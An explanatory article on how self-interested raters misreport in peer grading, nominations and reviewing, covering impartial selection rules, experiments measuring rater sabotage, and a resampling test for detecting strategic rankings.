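# Misreporting by self-interested raters in peer ranking and selection, and how to prevent it

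## When the people who judge are also in the running

In peer selection, the people who choose the winner may also win. Students mark each other's essays, astronomers rank each other's requests for telescope time, and colleagues vote on a prize that one of them will win. Organisers use such schemes because the participants often know each other's work better than any outsider does, and because in a large course nobody else has time to read everything. But each participant has a reason to distort their report. Here, a rater is anyone who nominates, ranks, grades or compares, and a candidate is any person, paper, proposal or AI model that may win.

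A ban on voting for oneself does not remove the temptation to misreport, as an example with three people shows. Suppose a, b and c may each nominate one or both of the others. The person with the most nominations wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If a nominates b and c, b nominates c, and c nominates b, then b and c have two nominations each, and each wins with probability one half. But if c sincerely thinks that b deserves the prize and withholds the nomination anyway, c lowers b's count to one and wins for certain. Olckers and Walsh (2022) use an example of this kind in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey of the field.

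b is in the same position. If both withhold, they tie again at one nomination each, and the outcome depends on a's opinion and a coin toss. If each nominates a instead, a wins with two nominations, although neither thought a deserved to win.

### Reports and how to add them up

Organisers ask raters for nominations, which name one or more candidates as worthy, rankings, which put candidates in order, or grades, which give each candidate a number. Olckers and Walsh suggest matching the form to what raters know, with nominations for raters who can only sort colleagues into worthy and unworthy, and rankings for those who can order colleagues but not say by how much they differ. In one peer-grading project described in their survey, students disliked ranking because the result looked the same whether two submissions were nearly equal or one was very good and the other did not work at all.

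Researchers draw nominations as a graph, with one point for each person and an arrow from i to j when i nominates j. A candidate's support is the number of arrows pointing at them. The example above has four arrows: a to b, a to c, b to c and c to b. Each rater controls only their own outgoing arrows, but the winner depends on how everyone's incoming arrows compare, so a rater's nominations of other people can affect the rater's own chance of winning.

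A common way to combine rankings is the Borda count, which gives points for each position and adds them up. If each of n people ranks the n − 1 others, and $r_i(j)$ is the position in which rater i places candidate j (1 is the best), then j's total is

$$B(j)=\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl(n-1-r_i(j)\bigr).$$

In a group of ten, first place is worth eight points and last place is worth none. A rater who moves the strongest rival from first to last therefore takes eight points off that rival's total, whereas withholding a nomination takes off one.

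Some schemes show raters two candidates at a time and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It gives each item i a score $s_i$ and predicts

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Two candidates with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison, and a candidate with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. An analyst chooses the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so a candidate gains as much from a fall in a rival's score as from an equal rise in their own.

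### Impartial and strategyproof rules

An impartial rule is one under which no rater's report can change that rater's own chance of winning, or own rank or grade. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, give the exact condition for a single prize. Let φ be the rule that turns everybody's nominations into a winner, let $x_i$ be the report of rater i, and let $x_{-i}$ be the reports of everyone else. Then for every i, every pair of reports $x_i$ and $x_i'$, and every $x_{-i}$,

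$$\varphi(x_i,x_{-i})=i \iff \varphi(x_i',x_{-i})=i.$$

Under this condition, if the others' nominations are fixed, i's report cannot change whether i wins. If the rule involves chance, i's report cannot change i's probability of winning.

Choosing whoever gets the most nominations fails this test, whatever the tie-break rule. Suppose there are three people, and a nominates b, b nominates c, and c nominates a. Each has one nomination, and suppose the tie-break favours a. If a had nominated c instead, c would have won with two. So a's report decides whether a wins, and if a sincerely prefers c, a can win by nominating b instead. Holzman and Moulin use the same argument for larger groups.

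A rule is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Whether a rater does better depends on what they care about. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) assumes that a rater gets a benefit of one if selected and zero otherwise, which makes strategyproof and impartial equivalent. Suppose that switching from report A to report B changes a rater's chance of being selected. If the switch raises that chance, a rater whose honest report is A gains by sending B. If it lowers the chance, a rater whose honest report is B gains by sending A. So under a strategyproof rule, raters cannot affect their own chance of being selected, which is what impartial means.

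If raters also care about who else is selected, a rule can be impartial without being strategyproof, or strategyproof without being impartial. Suppose an organiser splits the raters into two groups and lets the first group choose a winner from the second. This partition rule is impartial because nobody in the first group can win and nobody in the second has a say. But a rater in the first group can still help a friend in the second with a false report, so the rule is not strategyproof for that rater. Alon and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. If raters value the selection of each person they support at least as highly as their own, then choosing the candidates with the most support is strategyproof, since nobody gains by dropping a nomination, but it is not impartial. Fischer and Klimm note in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that their results still hold if raters put their own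 selection first and that of their nominees second.

Another limit of impartiality is that it gives raters who care only about winning no reason to tell the truth, even though it removes their reason to lie. Holzman and Moulin observe that every report is then a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report ever serves the rater better. They conclude that one can set incentives aside and ask only how well the rule pools disinterested opinions. That seems reasonable for a small circle of scholars who already know each other's work, but less so for a student with a pile of essays to mark, because careful marking takes an evening and the rule does not reward it. Olckers and Walsh add that an impartial rule may choose someone whom nobody really supports, and no rater gains by sending the report that would prevent it. Some models assume that people tell the truth when they lose nothing by it.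 Fischer and Klimm suggest adding peer prediction, a kind of payment that rewards honest reports by comparing raters with each other.

### Two kinds of stake

In most of these cases the rater is a candidate, but a rater who has no chance of winning may still benefit from some outcome. For example, a juror's former pupil may have entered the competition, or a person paid to compare AI answers may want one political slant to prevail. Moulin (2010), in the lecture slides *Impartial decision making among peers*, takes several kinds of decision and separates the part that affects a rater's interests from the part on which the rater only has an opinion.

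| Decision | Where the rater's interest lies | Where the rater has only an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum of money | My share | How the others split the remainder |
| Awarding a prize | Do I win? | Who wins if I do not? |
| Ranking by peers | My rank | The order of the others |
| A biased jury | Does one of mine win? | Who wins among mine, or among the others? |

The method works when the results a rater can affect are separate from the results the rater cares about. This is often possible when the rater is also a candidate. The organiser knows which essay belongs to which student and can make sure that no student's marks affect that student's own result. With a biased juror, the organiser has to know which candidates the juror counts as their own, and entry forms don't record that. Even full knowledge does not help if the juror has a favourite between two finalists, because no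 rule can use the juror's choice between them without giving the juror influence over which one wins. The organiser can only discard the report, check it, or pay the juror for honesty.

Olckers and Walsh note that most models assume raters care only about their own chance of being selected, although favours to friends and relatives are common in the field studies. There is also a literature on jurors with favourites, much of it by the economist Pablo Amorós, and *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025) cites a good deal of it.

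### Defences and what they cost

Olckers and Walsh sort the defences into impartial rules, audits and rewards. Under impartial rules, a rater's report cannot affect the rater's own result. Audits allow that influence but add a risk that misreporting will be discovered, for example when an instructor re-marks some of the essays or an aid agency surveys some of the households that claim to be poor. Rewards for accurate reports can be money or something else, such as the higher grade that students receive in one peer-grading scheme when they grade others well. An organiser can combine all three defences in one process.

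Theorists have worked mostly on impartial rules. The survey counts 37 papers on them, 21 of which take nominations as the input. This is probably partly because the other defences need something to check a report against. An audit needs a fact that somebody can establish with reasonable effort, and even then a disagreement does not prove a lie, because honest raters make mistakes. A rater who is rewarded for agreeing with the majority does best to report the answer they expect the majority to give, even if they think it is wrong. When a report is purely a matter of taste, a rater can always say that it was sincere.

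Impartial rules need no such yardstick, but they have drawbacks, which researchers measure in several ways. Most often, they measure how far the winner's support falls short of the best-supported candidate's. The approximation ratio is the expected support of the chosen candidate divided by the support of the best-supported one, in the worst case over all possible reports. (Alon and colleagues invert the fraction, so their ratio of four is 1/4 here.) Researchers can also take the difference between the two levels of support. If a rule picks someone with five nominations when the best-supported candidate has eight, the ratio in that instance is 5/8 and the difference is three nominations. The two measures can give quite different impressions, since a ratio of one half may mean that the winner had one nomination against two, or fifty against a hundred.

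Another drawback is that many reports go unused. If an organiser splits the raters at random into two groups and counts only nominations between groups, each nomination has a 50% chance of being ignored because both people are in the same group. In an example from Alon and colleagues with six people and two places to fill, their partition rule selects a pair with four nominations in total, while the most-nominated pair has five.

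Barring reviewers from judging their rivals' proposals also sends those proposals to people who know less about them, because the people best able to judge a proposal have often submitted something similar. Olckers and Walsh describe a method by Dhull and colleagues that gives each pairing of reviewer and paper a weight for expertise. It then looks for the assignment that makes the reviews most accurate without having anyone review a paper that competes with their own.

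Reviewers may prefer safe work even when an impartial rule leaves them nothing to gain from lying. In distributed peer review, everyone who submits a proposal must review a set of the others. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that Merrifield and Saari, who proposed such a scheme for telescope time, feared most that it would push decisions towards "conservative mediocrity".

### Early history

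The problem is much older than the theory. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) starts with the ostracisms of Athens in the fifth century BC. Citizens scratched a name on a piece of pottery, and the city expelled the man with the most votes if there were enough votes. Selection meant exile rather than a prize, but voters still had a reason to misreport. A citizen who feared exile could lower his risk by voting for another man who was likely to attract many votes, whether or not that man deserved to be expelled.

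In 1621 Pope Gregory XV made the rules for papal elections nearly impartial by forbidding cardinals to vote for themselves and keeping the requirement of two-thirds of the votes. A cardinal's ballot then never adds to his own total, and it cannot give a rival a win he would otherwise have had, because two candidates cannot both have two-thirds. The drawback is that many rounds end without a pope. To enforce the ban while keeping ballots secret, each cardinal signed his ballot under a sealed fold, and the signatures were checked only if the winner had exactly the minimum number of votes. Pius XII simplified the ballot in 1945 and removed the signature, which made the ban unenforceable. *An axiomatic analysis of the papal conclave* (Mackenzie, 2020) recommends a return to Gregory's system.

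Impartiality first appears as a formal condition in work on dividing money. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) considers partners who must share a profit. Each partner reports only how the *others* compare, for instance that one deserves twice as much as another, and no report affects the share of the partner who makes it. If some division fits every report, the rule must choose it. For three partners, exactly one rule meets these conditions, and it sometimes leaves some of the money undistributed. For example, if the first partner says that the second deserves twice as much as the third, while the second and third each say that the other two deserve equal shares, the rule works out each share from the other two partners' reports and gives the partners 1/3, 2/5 and 1/4. These add up to 59/60, so 1/60 goes to nobody. With four or more partners, a rule can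 avoid this waste by cutting the dollar into as many parts as there are partners. For each part, a different partner collects whatever is left over and has no say in how the others divide it.

A prize is harder because nobody can hand out part of it. Two papers independently began the study of this case. Alon and colleagues, working from computer science, asked how close a strategyproof rule can come to selecting the candidates with the most support. Their examples included websites that link to each other and Twitter users racing to a million followers, who could improve their chances by following nobody. Holzman and Moulin, working from economics, asked which desirable properties an impartial rule can combine. Both papers found that such a rule must sometimes choose very badly if it uses no randomness. Later work has kept the graph of nominations and looked for ways around that result.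 Most recently, *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) gives the rule a forecast of the most suitable candidates before it counts any nominations.

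## What a rater can gain by misreporting, and how often raters do it

Before accepting the drawbacks of an impartial rule, an organiser should work out how much a rater could gain by misreporting under the current rule, and how many raters would do it. The organiser can mostly calculate the gain with simple arithmetic, but needs evidence to estimate how many raters would misreport. In the experiments so far, most people cheated much less than they could have.

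### Averaged grades

Suppose students grade each other's essays from 0 to 10, nobody grades their own, and the instructor ranks the essays by average grade. A student's grades don't affect their own average, but lowering another essay's average makes it easier to finish ahead of that essay. So a student who cares only about their own place never loses by giving zero to every essay they grade, even without reading it, and may gain. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, call this a fixed strategy because it works however good or bad the student's own essay is.

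A single zero lowers an essay's average less when more students grade it. If k students grade each essay, a rater who thinks an essay deserves x can lower its average by at most x/k. For an essay that deserves an 8, that is about 2.7 points with three graders and 0.8 points with ten. A drop of 2.7 points is enough for the rater's own essay to overtake one that is two points ahead. Adding graders is only a partial remedy because each student then grades more essays and can pull down more rivals, though each by less.

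Other ways of combining grades change the incentive to misreport without removing it. Suppose the instructor takes the median of three grades. If the other two graders both gave 8, a single zero has no effect. But if they gave 6 and 7, a rater who thinks the work deserves a 9 can lower the median from 7 to 6 by giving a zero. The instructor could also adjust the grades so that those given by each student have the same average. Giving everyone a zero then gains nothing, but a student can still lower one rival's grade by raising another's, as in a ranking.

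### Rankings

A rater who ranks cannot put everyone last, because moving one rival down moves another up. Stelmakh and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example in which five people each submit one work. Each person ranks three of the others' works, each work gets three reviews, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Four reviewers are honest, and the fifth is strategic and knows the true order of the three works they rank.

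The table below shows one possible assignment. The works run from A, the best, to E, the worst. Each rater ranks three works, which get two, one and zero Borda points from first to last.

| Reviewer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of A | own | | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Author of B | 2 | own | | 1 | 0 |
| Author of C | 2 | 1 | own | | 0 |
| Author of D | 2 | 1 | 0 | own | |
| Author of E | | 2 | 1 | 0 | own |
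| Total if all are honest | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The author of B can gain by ranking A last instead of first. A then has four points and ties with B for first place. Ranking A last doesn't help C's author, because A still has four points and B has at least four, while C has three. C's author can gain by ranking B last instead of second, which leaves B with three points, level with C. D's author can't gain from any order, because A, B and C all stay ahead of D even without the points that D's author controls.

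Stelmakh and colleagues compare each fixed way of reordering the three works with an honest ranking, averaging over all possible assignments. No reordering beats honesty for every position the reviewer's own work might hold. A reviewer who wants to cheat therefore has to know roughly how good their own work is and which rivals it could overtake. A wrong guess can backfire, because demoting one work moves another up, and that one may pass the reviewer's own. This makes cheating harder with rankings, but a rater who knows the field well can still gain.

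### Prizes and pass marks

Whether the number of winners is fixed matters as much as the form of the reports. A scheme that passes everyone with an average grade of at least 7 is impartial if nobody grades their own work, and it uses every grade. With a fixed number of prizes K, a candidate wins only if fewer than K others score higher, so any rival near the cut-off may be the one keeping that candidate from winning.

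An absolute pass mark weakens the temptation to misreport but does not always remove it. If thirty proposals pass and there is money for only twenty, the organiser has to raise the mark, and the applicants are rivals again. Winners may also value a distinction less when many people hold it. And since a pass mark gives raters no reason to be strict, a rater loses nothing by inflating a friend's grade.

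A fixed pot of money shared by all winners is an intermediate case. If k winners split it equally, removing one multiplies each remaining share by k/(k − 1), which doubles the share when there are two winners and raises it by about 11% when there are ten.

The gain also shrinks as the contest grows. In a group of ten with one prize, a rater who marks the leader down far enough passes the prize to one of the nine others. At a conference that accepts 2,500 of 10,000 papers, a reviewer who gets an acceptable paper rejected frees one place that any of 7,500 rejected papers could take. If the reviewer's own paper is among them and they have no idea where it ranks, it has about a one in 7,500 chance of getting that place. On these numbers, sabotage, meaning giving a competitor a lower rating than the rater believes is deserved, gains a reviewer very little at a large conference. It gains them more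 if the organisers compare papers in small batches, or if the reviewer is racing the authors to publish the same idea.

### What people do in experiments

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested whether rivalry makes reviews less fair. Balietti (2016) describes the set-up in *Does Competition Make Peer Review More Unfair?*. In a laboratory, 144 people drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round a participant scored three images by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Images with high scores went on display and earned their creators money. In one version every displayed image earned a fixed sum, and in the competitive version the creators of displayed images shared the reward.

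Reviewers and creators who had chosen the same exhibition were direct competitors. Balietti reports that a consistent number of reviewers deliberately marked such competitors down, and that reviewers agreed less with each other as a result. The researchers also asked 620 outside raters, who had nothing to gain, to judge the images. Based on those ratings, more good images were rejected under competition, and more weak ones were accepted without it. Competition also made the images more varied and innovative, so an organiser who removes all rivalry from a creative contest may lose some of that benefit.

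Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had a more reliable standard for checking ratings than outsiders' opinions. They gave 160 students, in groups of eight, half an hour to complete form letters and address the envelopes by hand. The students then counted the envelopes in each other's boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count and rate everything.

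Students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some groups the most productive student also won $25, and in some groups the other students' ratings counted towards each student's pay. In groups with both, students credited each other with an average of 7.6 quality-adjusted envelopes, about a fifth fewer than the 9.6 credited by a letter carrier. When there was no bonus to compete for, students rated each other slightly generously, if anything.

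Some of this sabotage was not calculated. In the groups that had a bonus but where only the experimenter's rating counted, students still rated each other about one envelope below the letter carrier's figure, although nobody could gain from it. Carpenter and colleagues attribute 47% of the sabotage to this kind of emotional response to competition. The estimate is rough, because the one-envelope gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). If it is roughly right, an impartial rule would not prevent all unfair ratings, because it would remove the gain from sabotage but not the irritation with a rival.

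The students also misreported quality more readily than output, perhaps because anyone can recount a box of envelopes, while the quality of handwriting is partly a matter of opinion. In groups with both a bonus and peer ratings, the students' counts were systematically wrong only for rivals who had produced more than they had. On average, they reported a rival's lead of four envelopes as three. Their quality scores were too low even for rivals with the same output, by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap widened as a rival's lead grew. Only nine of roughly 280 counts in these groups were zero, although reporting zero for everyone was the best strategy. An organiser who asks for facts that somebody could check will probably see less sabotage than one who asks for impressions.

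Sabotage also reduced output indirectly, because students who expected unfair treatment worked less. Only 60% of the students in these groups expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. The bonus alone raised output from 13.7 envelopes per person to 14.8. When rivals could also affect the result, output fell to 12.3, below the level with no bonus.

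Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) made cheating even easier in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*. In their experiment, 140 participants in groups of five had three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper. They learned only afterwards that they would score all five lists from 0 to 10, including their own, and that the highest total would win 500 Swedish kronor (about $50). The losers got 50 kronor. The scores stayed anonymous, so the best strategy was to give oneself a 10 and everyone else a zero.

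Only eight people, or 5.7%, did that. Milder bias was common. Participants gave themselves 7.14 points on average and the others 4.32. If everyone had scored honestly and without error, the two averages would have been equal, because each list had one score from its author and four from the rest of the group. Some of the gap may come from vanity, since people can sincerely think their own ideas are the best.

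The tournament still picked out good work to some extent. An independent score ranked the five lists in each group by how many ideas they contained and how rare those ideas were. The person with the best list won 38% of the time, the next three won 30%, 19% and 11% of the time, and the person with the worst list never won. If everybody had cheated as much as possible, all five totals would have tied and each person would have had a 20% chance of winning.

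Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the restraint as a fear of looking like a cheat. In their model, losers get a utility of zero and the winner i gets

$$1-\theta\,\tilde c_i,$$

where 1 stands for the prize, $\tilde c_i$ is how much the others believe i cheated, and θ is how much i minds. In the equilibrium that they construct for N players, each player either scores everyone honestly or raises their own score just enough to reach a winning total T. A player of true quality $x_i$ has to exaggerate by $T-Nx_i$ to get there, and does so with probability

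$$s_i=\frac{1}{\theta\,(T-Nx_i)}.$$

At this rate of cheating, the shame exactly offsets the pleasure of the prize. Better players need to exaggerate less to reach T, so they can cheat more often for the same loss of reputation, and they win more often.

The experiment supports the pattern of winners better than the explanation for it. Half of the participants knew before scoring that everyone would later see the independent ranking, which should have made an undeserved win more embarrassing. Of the eight participants who cheated all-out, two were in this half and six in the other. But the person with the best list did not win significantly more often when participants knew this, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. People may simply dislike lying, whether or not anyone suspects them.

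### Promotion reviews at a firm

Colleagues who compete for promotion know each other and have careers at stake, so laboratory experiments may not predict how they rate each other. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) examines 7,778 ratings of 153 employees at a Chinese professional service firm between 2010 and 2014. Everyone in a department rated everyone else from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, employees had to rank in the top half of those at their level in the department and meet objective requirements such as attendance, academic qualifications and project experience.

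Those requirements provide a test, because meeting them should raise an employee's ratings by about the same amount whether or not the rater is a rival. Huang and colleagues treat raters of the same rank as rivals. The table shows their estimates, in points, relative to the rating that a rater of another rank would give an employee who has not yet met the requirements.

| | Requirements not yet met | Requirements met |
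|---|---|---|
| Rater of another rank | 0 | +0.17 |
| Rater of the same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Meeting the requirements raised the ratings an employee received from raters of other ranks by 0.17 points but lowered those from raters of the same rank by 0.33 points. Huang and colleagues interpret this as raters sabotaging their strongest competitors, and possibly rating weaker ones generously to hide it.

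The results in the table may also reflect kindness rather than sabotage. Rivals scored the qualified employees only slightly lower than other raters did, and most of the effect comes from the more generous scores they gave colleagues who had not yet qualified. People of the same rank may be friends, and may go easy on someone who is struggling. Since the firm compared employees with others at their level, this generosity hurts the qualified as much as a low score would. But the motive matters to an organiser, because a warning against sabotage will not deter people who think they are being nice.

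The distortion made little difference to the overall result, because rivals' ratings carried little weight next to everyone else's. Ratings from colleagues of other ranks alone correlated at 0.98 with the overall ratings. When Huang and colleagues simulated promotions without rivals' ratings, the average chance of promotion changed by only 0.03 percentage points, although individual chances moved more. A firm that lets people of all ranks rate each other therefore has some protection against sabotage without any special rule, unlike a class of students who all compete for the same grades.

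### Reviewers with papers of their own

Comparing academic conference reviewers who have a paper in the running with those who do not could help measure sabotage. One conference recruited some of its reviewers from among the authors, and they gave scores similar to the other reviewers', except that they were slightly harsher about clarity. This is weak evidence for or against sabotage, because reviewers invited in the usual way often have papers under review too.

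Even a large gap between the groups would not prove sabotage. People who have submitted a paper are likely to work on the topics they review, and experts can be harsh for honest reasons. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch reports a *PLOS ONE* study which found that the harshest critiques often come from the reviewers who know a field best. Authors may also be younger than other reviewers, or may resent having to review because they submitted. A better comparison would follow the same reviewers through years with and without a competing paper of their own. It would still need care, because people change fields and gain experience.

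Random assignment would avoid these problems, but researchers have rarely used it to study incentives. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found 52 published experiments in working peer review systems up to 2025, only two of which changed reviewers' incentives. One, at the *Journal of Public Economics*, tested shorter deadlines, a $100 reward for meeting them, and publishing each reviewer's turnaround time. The other, at *Critical Care Medicine*, paid $250 for a completed review. Both measured whether reviewers agreed to review and how fast they finished, but neither varied whether a reviewer stood to gain from a rival's rejection.

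Boudreau counts only journal articles, and computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so there may be relevant experiments outside the 52. Still, most of the causal evidence on rivalry comes from laboratories, where the stakes are a few dollars and the participants are strangers. It is unclear whether this leads the experiments to overstate or understate misreporting among scientists. A grant or a job is worth more than $25, which could make scientists misreport more, but they also have reputations to lose and an editor reads their reviews, which could make them misreport less.

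The review supports one of the innocent explanations for harsh scores. In an experiment by Boudreau and others on research proposals, small random differences in how close a reviewer's field was to the proposal shifted scores by nearly a point. Expertise alone can therefore produce gaps large enough that an observer might mistake them for sabotage.

### An early estimate of the damage

*Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* (Thurner and Hanel, 2010) uses a simulation to estimate how much harm self-interested reviewers could do. It models 1,000 scientists whose papers average 100 in quality, with a standard deviation of about 11. Two randomly chosen reviewers judge each paper, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides. A correct reviewer accepts papers at least as good as the average recently accepted paper. A self-interested reviewer rejects papers that are better than their own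 usual work or below 90 in quality, and accepts the rest.

When all reviewers are correct, the average quality of accepted papers rises above 120. If 10% of reviewers are self-interested, the average falls by about 10 points, or almost one standard deviation. If more than 70% are self-interested, the accepted papers are no better than the average submission.

The first 10% of self-interested reviewers have such a large effect partly because, in the model, correct reviewers compare each paper with those already accepted, so their standard keeps rising until very few papers meet it. With 10% self-interested reviewers, 18% of papers go to one reviewer of each kind. A mediocre paper sent to such a pair often gets one vote for and one against. Ties are decided by a coin toss, so half of these papers are accepted. Because so few excellent papers pass, this small number of mediocre ones is enough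 to lower the average.

The simulated reviewers also cheat more than most people in the experiments, who shaded their scores but rarely cheated as much as they could. Thurner and Hanel warn that peer review would do little better than chance if self-interested and random reviewers each made up about a third of the total. Actual peer review seems to do better than that. Boudreau notes that when separate groups of reviewers judged the same proposals to the US National Science Foundation, their assessments typically correlated at 0.5 to 0.7. The simulation is better evidence of how sensitive a strict selection process can be than of how much harm sabotage does in practice.

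In the model, replacing 10% of the correct reviewers with people who decide at random lowered quality by about as much as replacing them with self-interested reviewers. An impartial rule that leaves reviewers careless may therefore not help the organiser.

When Thurner and Hanel had the journal ask for papers one standard deviation above the recent average, the average quality of what it published fell. Only the correct reviewers applied the higher standard, so they accepted fewer papers while the self-interested reviewers went on accepting mediocre ones.

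## Testing for strategic ratings and auditing them

Experiments on strangers cannot show how the members of a particular class or panel behave. Organisers need evidence from their own raters, because an impartial rule has drawbacks even if everyone was already honest. Stelmakh and colleagues note that many important processes, including conference reviewing, still use rules that are not impartial. They argue that organisers could not make an informed choice because they had no tool for measuring misreporting.

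A simple check compares the scores that competitors give with scores from people who have nothing to gain. This works if competitors mark everybody down, but it can miss a more careful manipulator. Suppose a rater thinks three rivals deserve 8, 6 and 4, and reports 4, 6 and 8. The average and the spread are unchanged, although the strongest rival has lost four points. Rankings always have this problem, because every rater hands out the same set of positions. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore base their test on who wrote each submission, which the organiser also knows.

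### How the test works

An honest reviewer would rank the same works in the same order whichever work they had submitted, but a strategic reviewer's ranking depends on their own work, which determines which rivals are worth demoting. The null hypothesis is that every reviewer's ranking $\pi_i$ is independent of their own work, and the alternative is that at least one ranking is not.

For each reviewer, the test takes the final position of their own work and subtracts the average position it would have had if they had ranked their pile at random. If everyone has submitted one work, and $\Lambda_i$ is the position of reviewer i's work, the total is

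$$\tau=\sum_i\Bigl(\Lambda_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\bigl[\Lambda_i(\tilde\pi,\pi_{-i})\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is a random order of the same works and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other reviewers' rankings. Position 1 is the best, so a negative total means that reviewers' rankings help their own works more than random rankings would.

In the previous section's example of five works, A to E, B's author can tie for first place by ranking A last. B's author ranks A, D and E. Without that ranking, A and B have four points each, C has three, D has one and E has none. B finishes second if A gets any points from B's author, and ties for first otherwise. If B's author ranked the three works at random, A would come last a third of the time, so B's average position would be 5/3. The table shows this calculation for all five reviewers when only B's author cheats. The calculation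 for each reviewer treats the other four rankings as honest.

| Author of | Position of own work | Average with a random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5/3 | −2/3 |
| C | 3 | 8/3 | +1/3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The total is −1/3. If B's author had been honest too, it would have been +2/3.

These totals need a comparison, because an honest ranking can help or hurt the reviewer's own work by chance. The test keeps the rankings as they are, repeatedly reassigns the works to different authors at random so that nobody owns a work they ranked, and recalculates the total each time. If nobody manipulated, the real authorship is one draw from these possibilities, so its total should not stand out. In the five-person case, only one other authorship is possible, and its total is zero. The real total is lower, but with only two possibilities that could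 easily happen by chance. With 20 people who each rank four works, there are many alternatives. Stelmakh and colleagues sample 100 of them and report manipulation only if the real total is below the sixth-lowest, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

Dividing the total by the number of works gives an effect size. It measures how many places, on average, reviewers' rankings move their own works compared with random rankings.

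The test is more powerful if the organiser has a trustworthy reference ranking, such as an instructor's. The test can then measure each reviewer's ranking against honest reports, as in the table, instead of against the other reviewers' actual reports. This helps because people who manipulate their rankings tend to assume that most others are honest.

### When the assumptions fail

The false-alarm guarantee requires random assignment. The organiser may choose the pattern of who reviews how many works, but must place people and works in that pattern at random, apart from conflicts of interest. Many courses do this, but most conferences match papers to reviewers by expertise. If reviewers mostly get works of about the same standard as their own, even an honest ranking will move their own work more than it would move a random one, so the resampled totals no longer show what chance would produce.

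The other assumption is that a reviewer's honest errors and differences of taste are unrelated to what the reviewer submitted. Scientists may choose a method because they think the rival method is flawed. If their closest competitors use the rival method, honestly ranking those competitors' proposals low also helps their own, and the test may count this as manipulation.

Courses often violate this assumption in a milder way, because students who write better essays also tend to grade more accurately. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated two versions of this, and the false-alarm rate stayed within 5% in both. This is because students with strong work gain most by reversing the true order, while students with weak work do best by reporting it. If the students with strong work grade more accurately, their honest rankings look even less like manipulation.

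### Trying the test on 55 students

To evaluate the test, Stelmakh and colleagues needed people who were certain to manipulate, so they recruited 55 students from a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University and told them to rank others in whatever way would improve their own position. Each student had a value from 1 to 20, representing the quality of their work, and saw the values of four others. A Borda count combined the rankings. In the first four rounds, the students played against honest bots and learned after each round whether their ranking had helped them. In the fifth round, they played against each other.

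The most reliable strategy was to rank the closest rivals last. A player with a value of 10 who sees rivals with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them 2, 16, 7, 12. On average, this improves the player's own position, whatever their true rank. Many players began by reversing the true order, which helps strong players, hurts weak ones and gains nothing overall. The first two rows below cover only players whose strategy the researchers could identify. The other two show how often the test detected manipulation in 1,000 random draws of 20 players.

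| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed the true order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Put closest rivals last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Detected, with reference ranking | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Detected, without it | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

With a reference ranking, the test became more reliable as the players improved. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in round 5 to an unlucky assignment that left most players little room to gain. When they simulated the same mix of strategies with many other assignments, the test had reasonable power in every round.

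Without a reference ranking, the test missed most of the manipulation even though nearly everyone was manipulating. In simulations that added honest players, its power did not rise steadily with the share of manipulators, because a strategy that works against honest rivals can fail against rivals who are also manipulating. A negative result from one class therefore does not show that its members were honest. But this version of the test needs no extra grading, so the organiser can pool results from several years.

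Even with a reference ranking, the test detects only manipulation that succeeds. It cannot detect the reversed rankings that were common in round 1, although they distort everyone else's result just as badly.

The test also applies to the whole group and cannot identify individual cheats. Stelmakh and colleagues see this as an advantage, since nobody faces a personal accusation, but they warn against running the test on selected subgroups without a prior plan. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* applies a similar resampling method to suspected groups of colluding reviewers.

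### Auditing disagreements

An organiser who wants to hold individual raters to account has to check their reports against the facts. Checking every report would defeat the purpose of peer rating, so the organiser has to choose what to check.

*Targeting the Poor Using Community Information* (Rai, 2002) proposes using people's reports about each other to reduce the cost of audits. In the basic model, two neighbours each report whether they are poor and whether the other is. If one claims to be poor and the other disagrees, the agency audits them and punishes whoever lied. The threat of punishment can be enough to make both tell the truth, in which case their reports agree and the agency doesn't need to audit them. Rai finds that such reports don't help if audits cannot verify them, or if the agency cannot commit to a fixed budget for the community.

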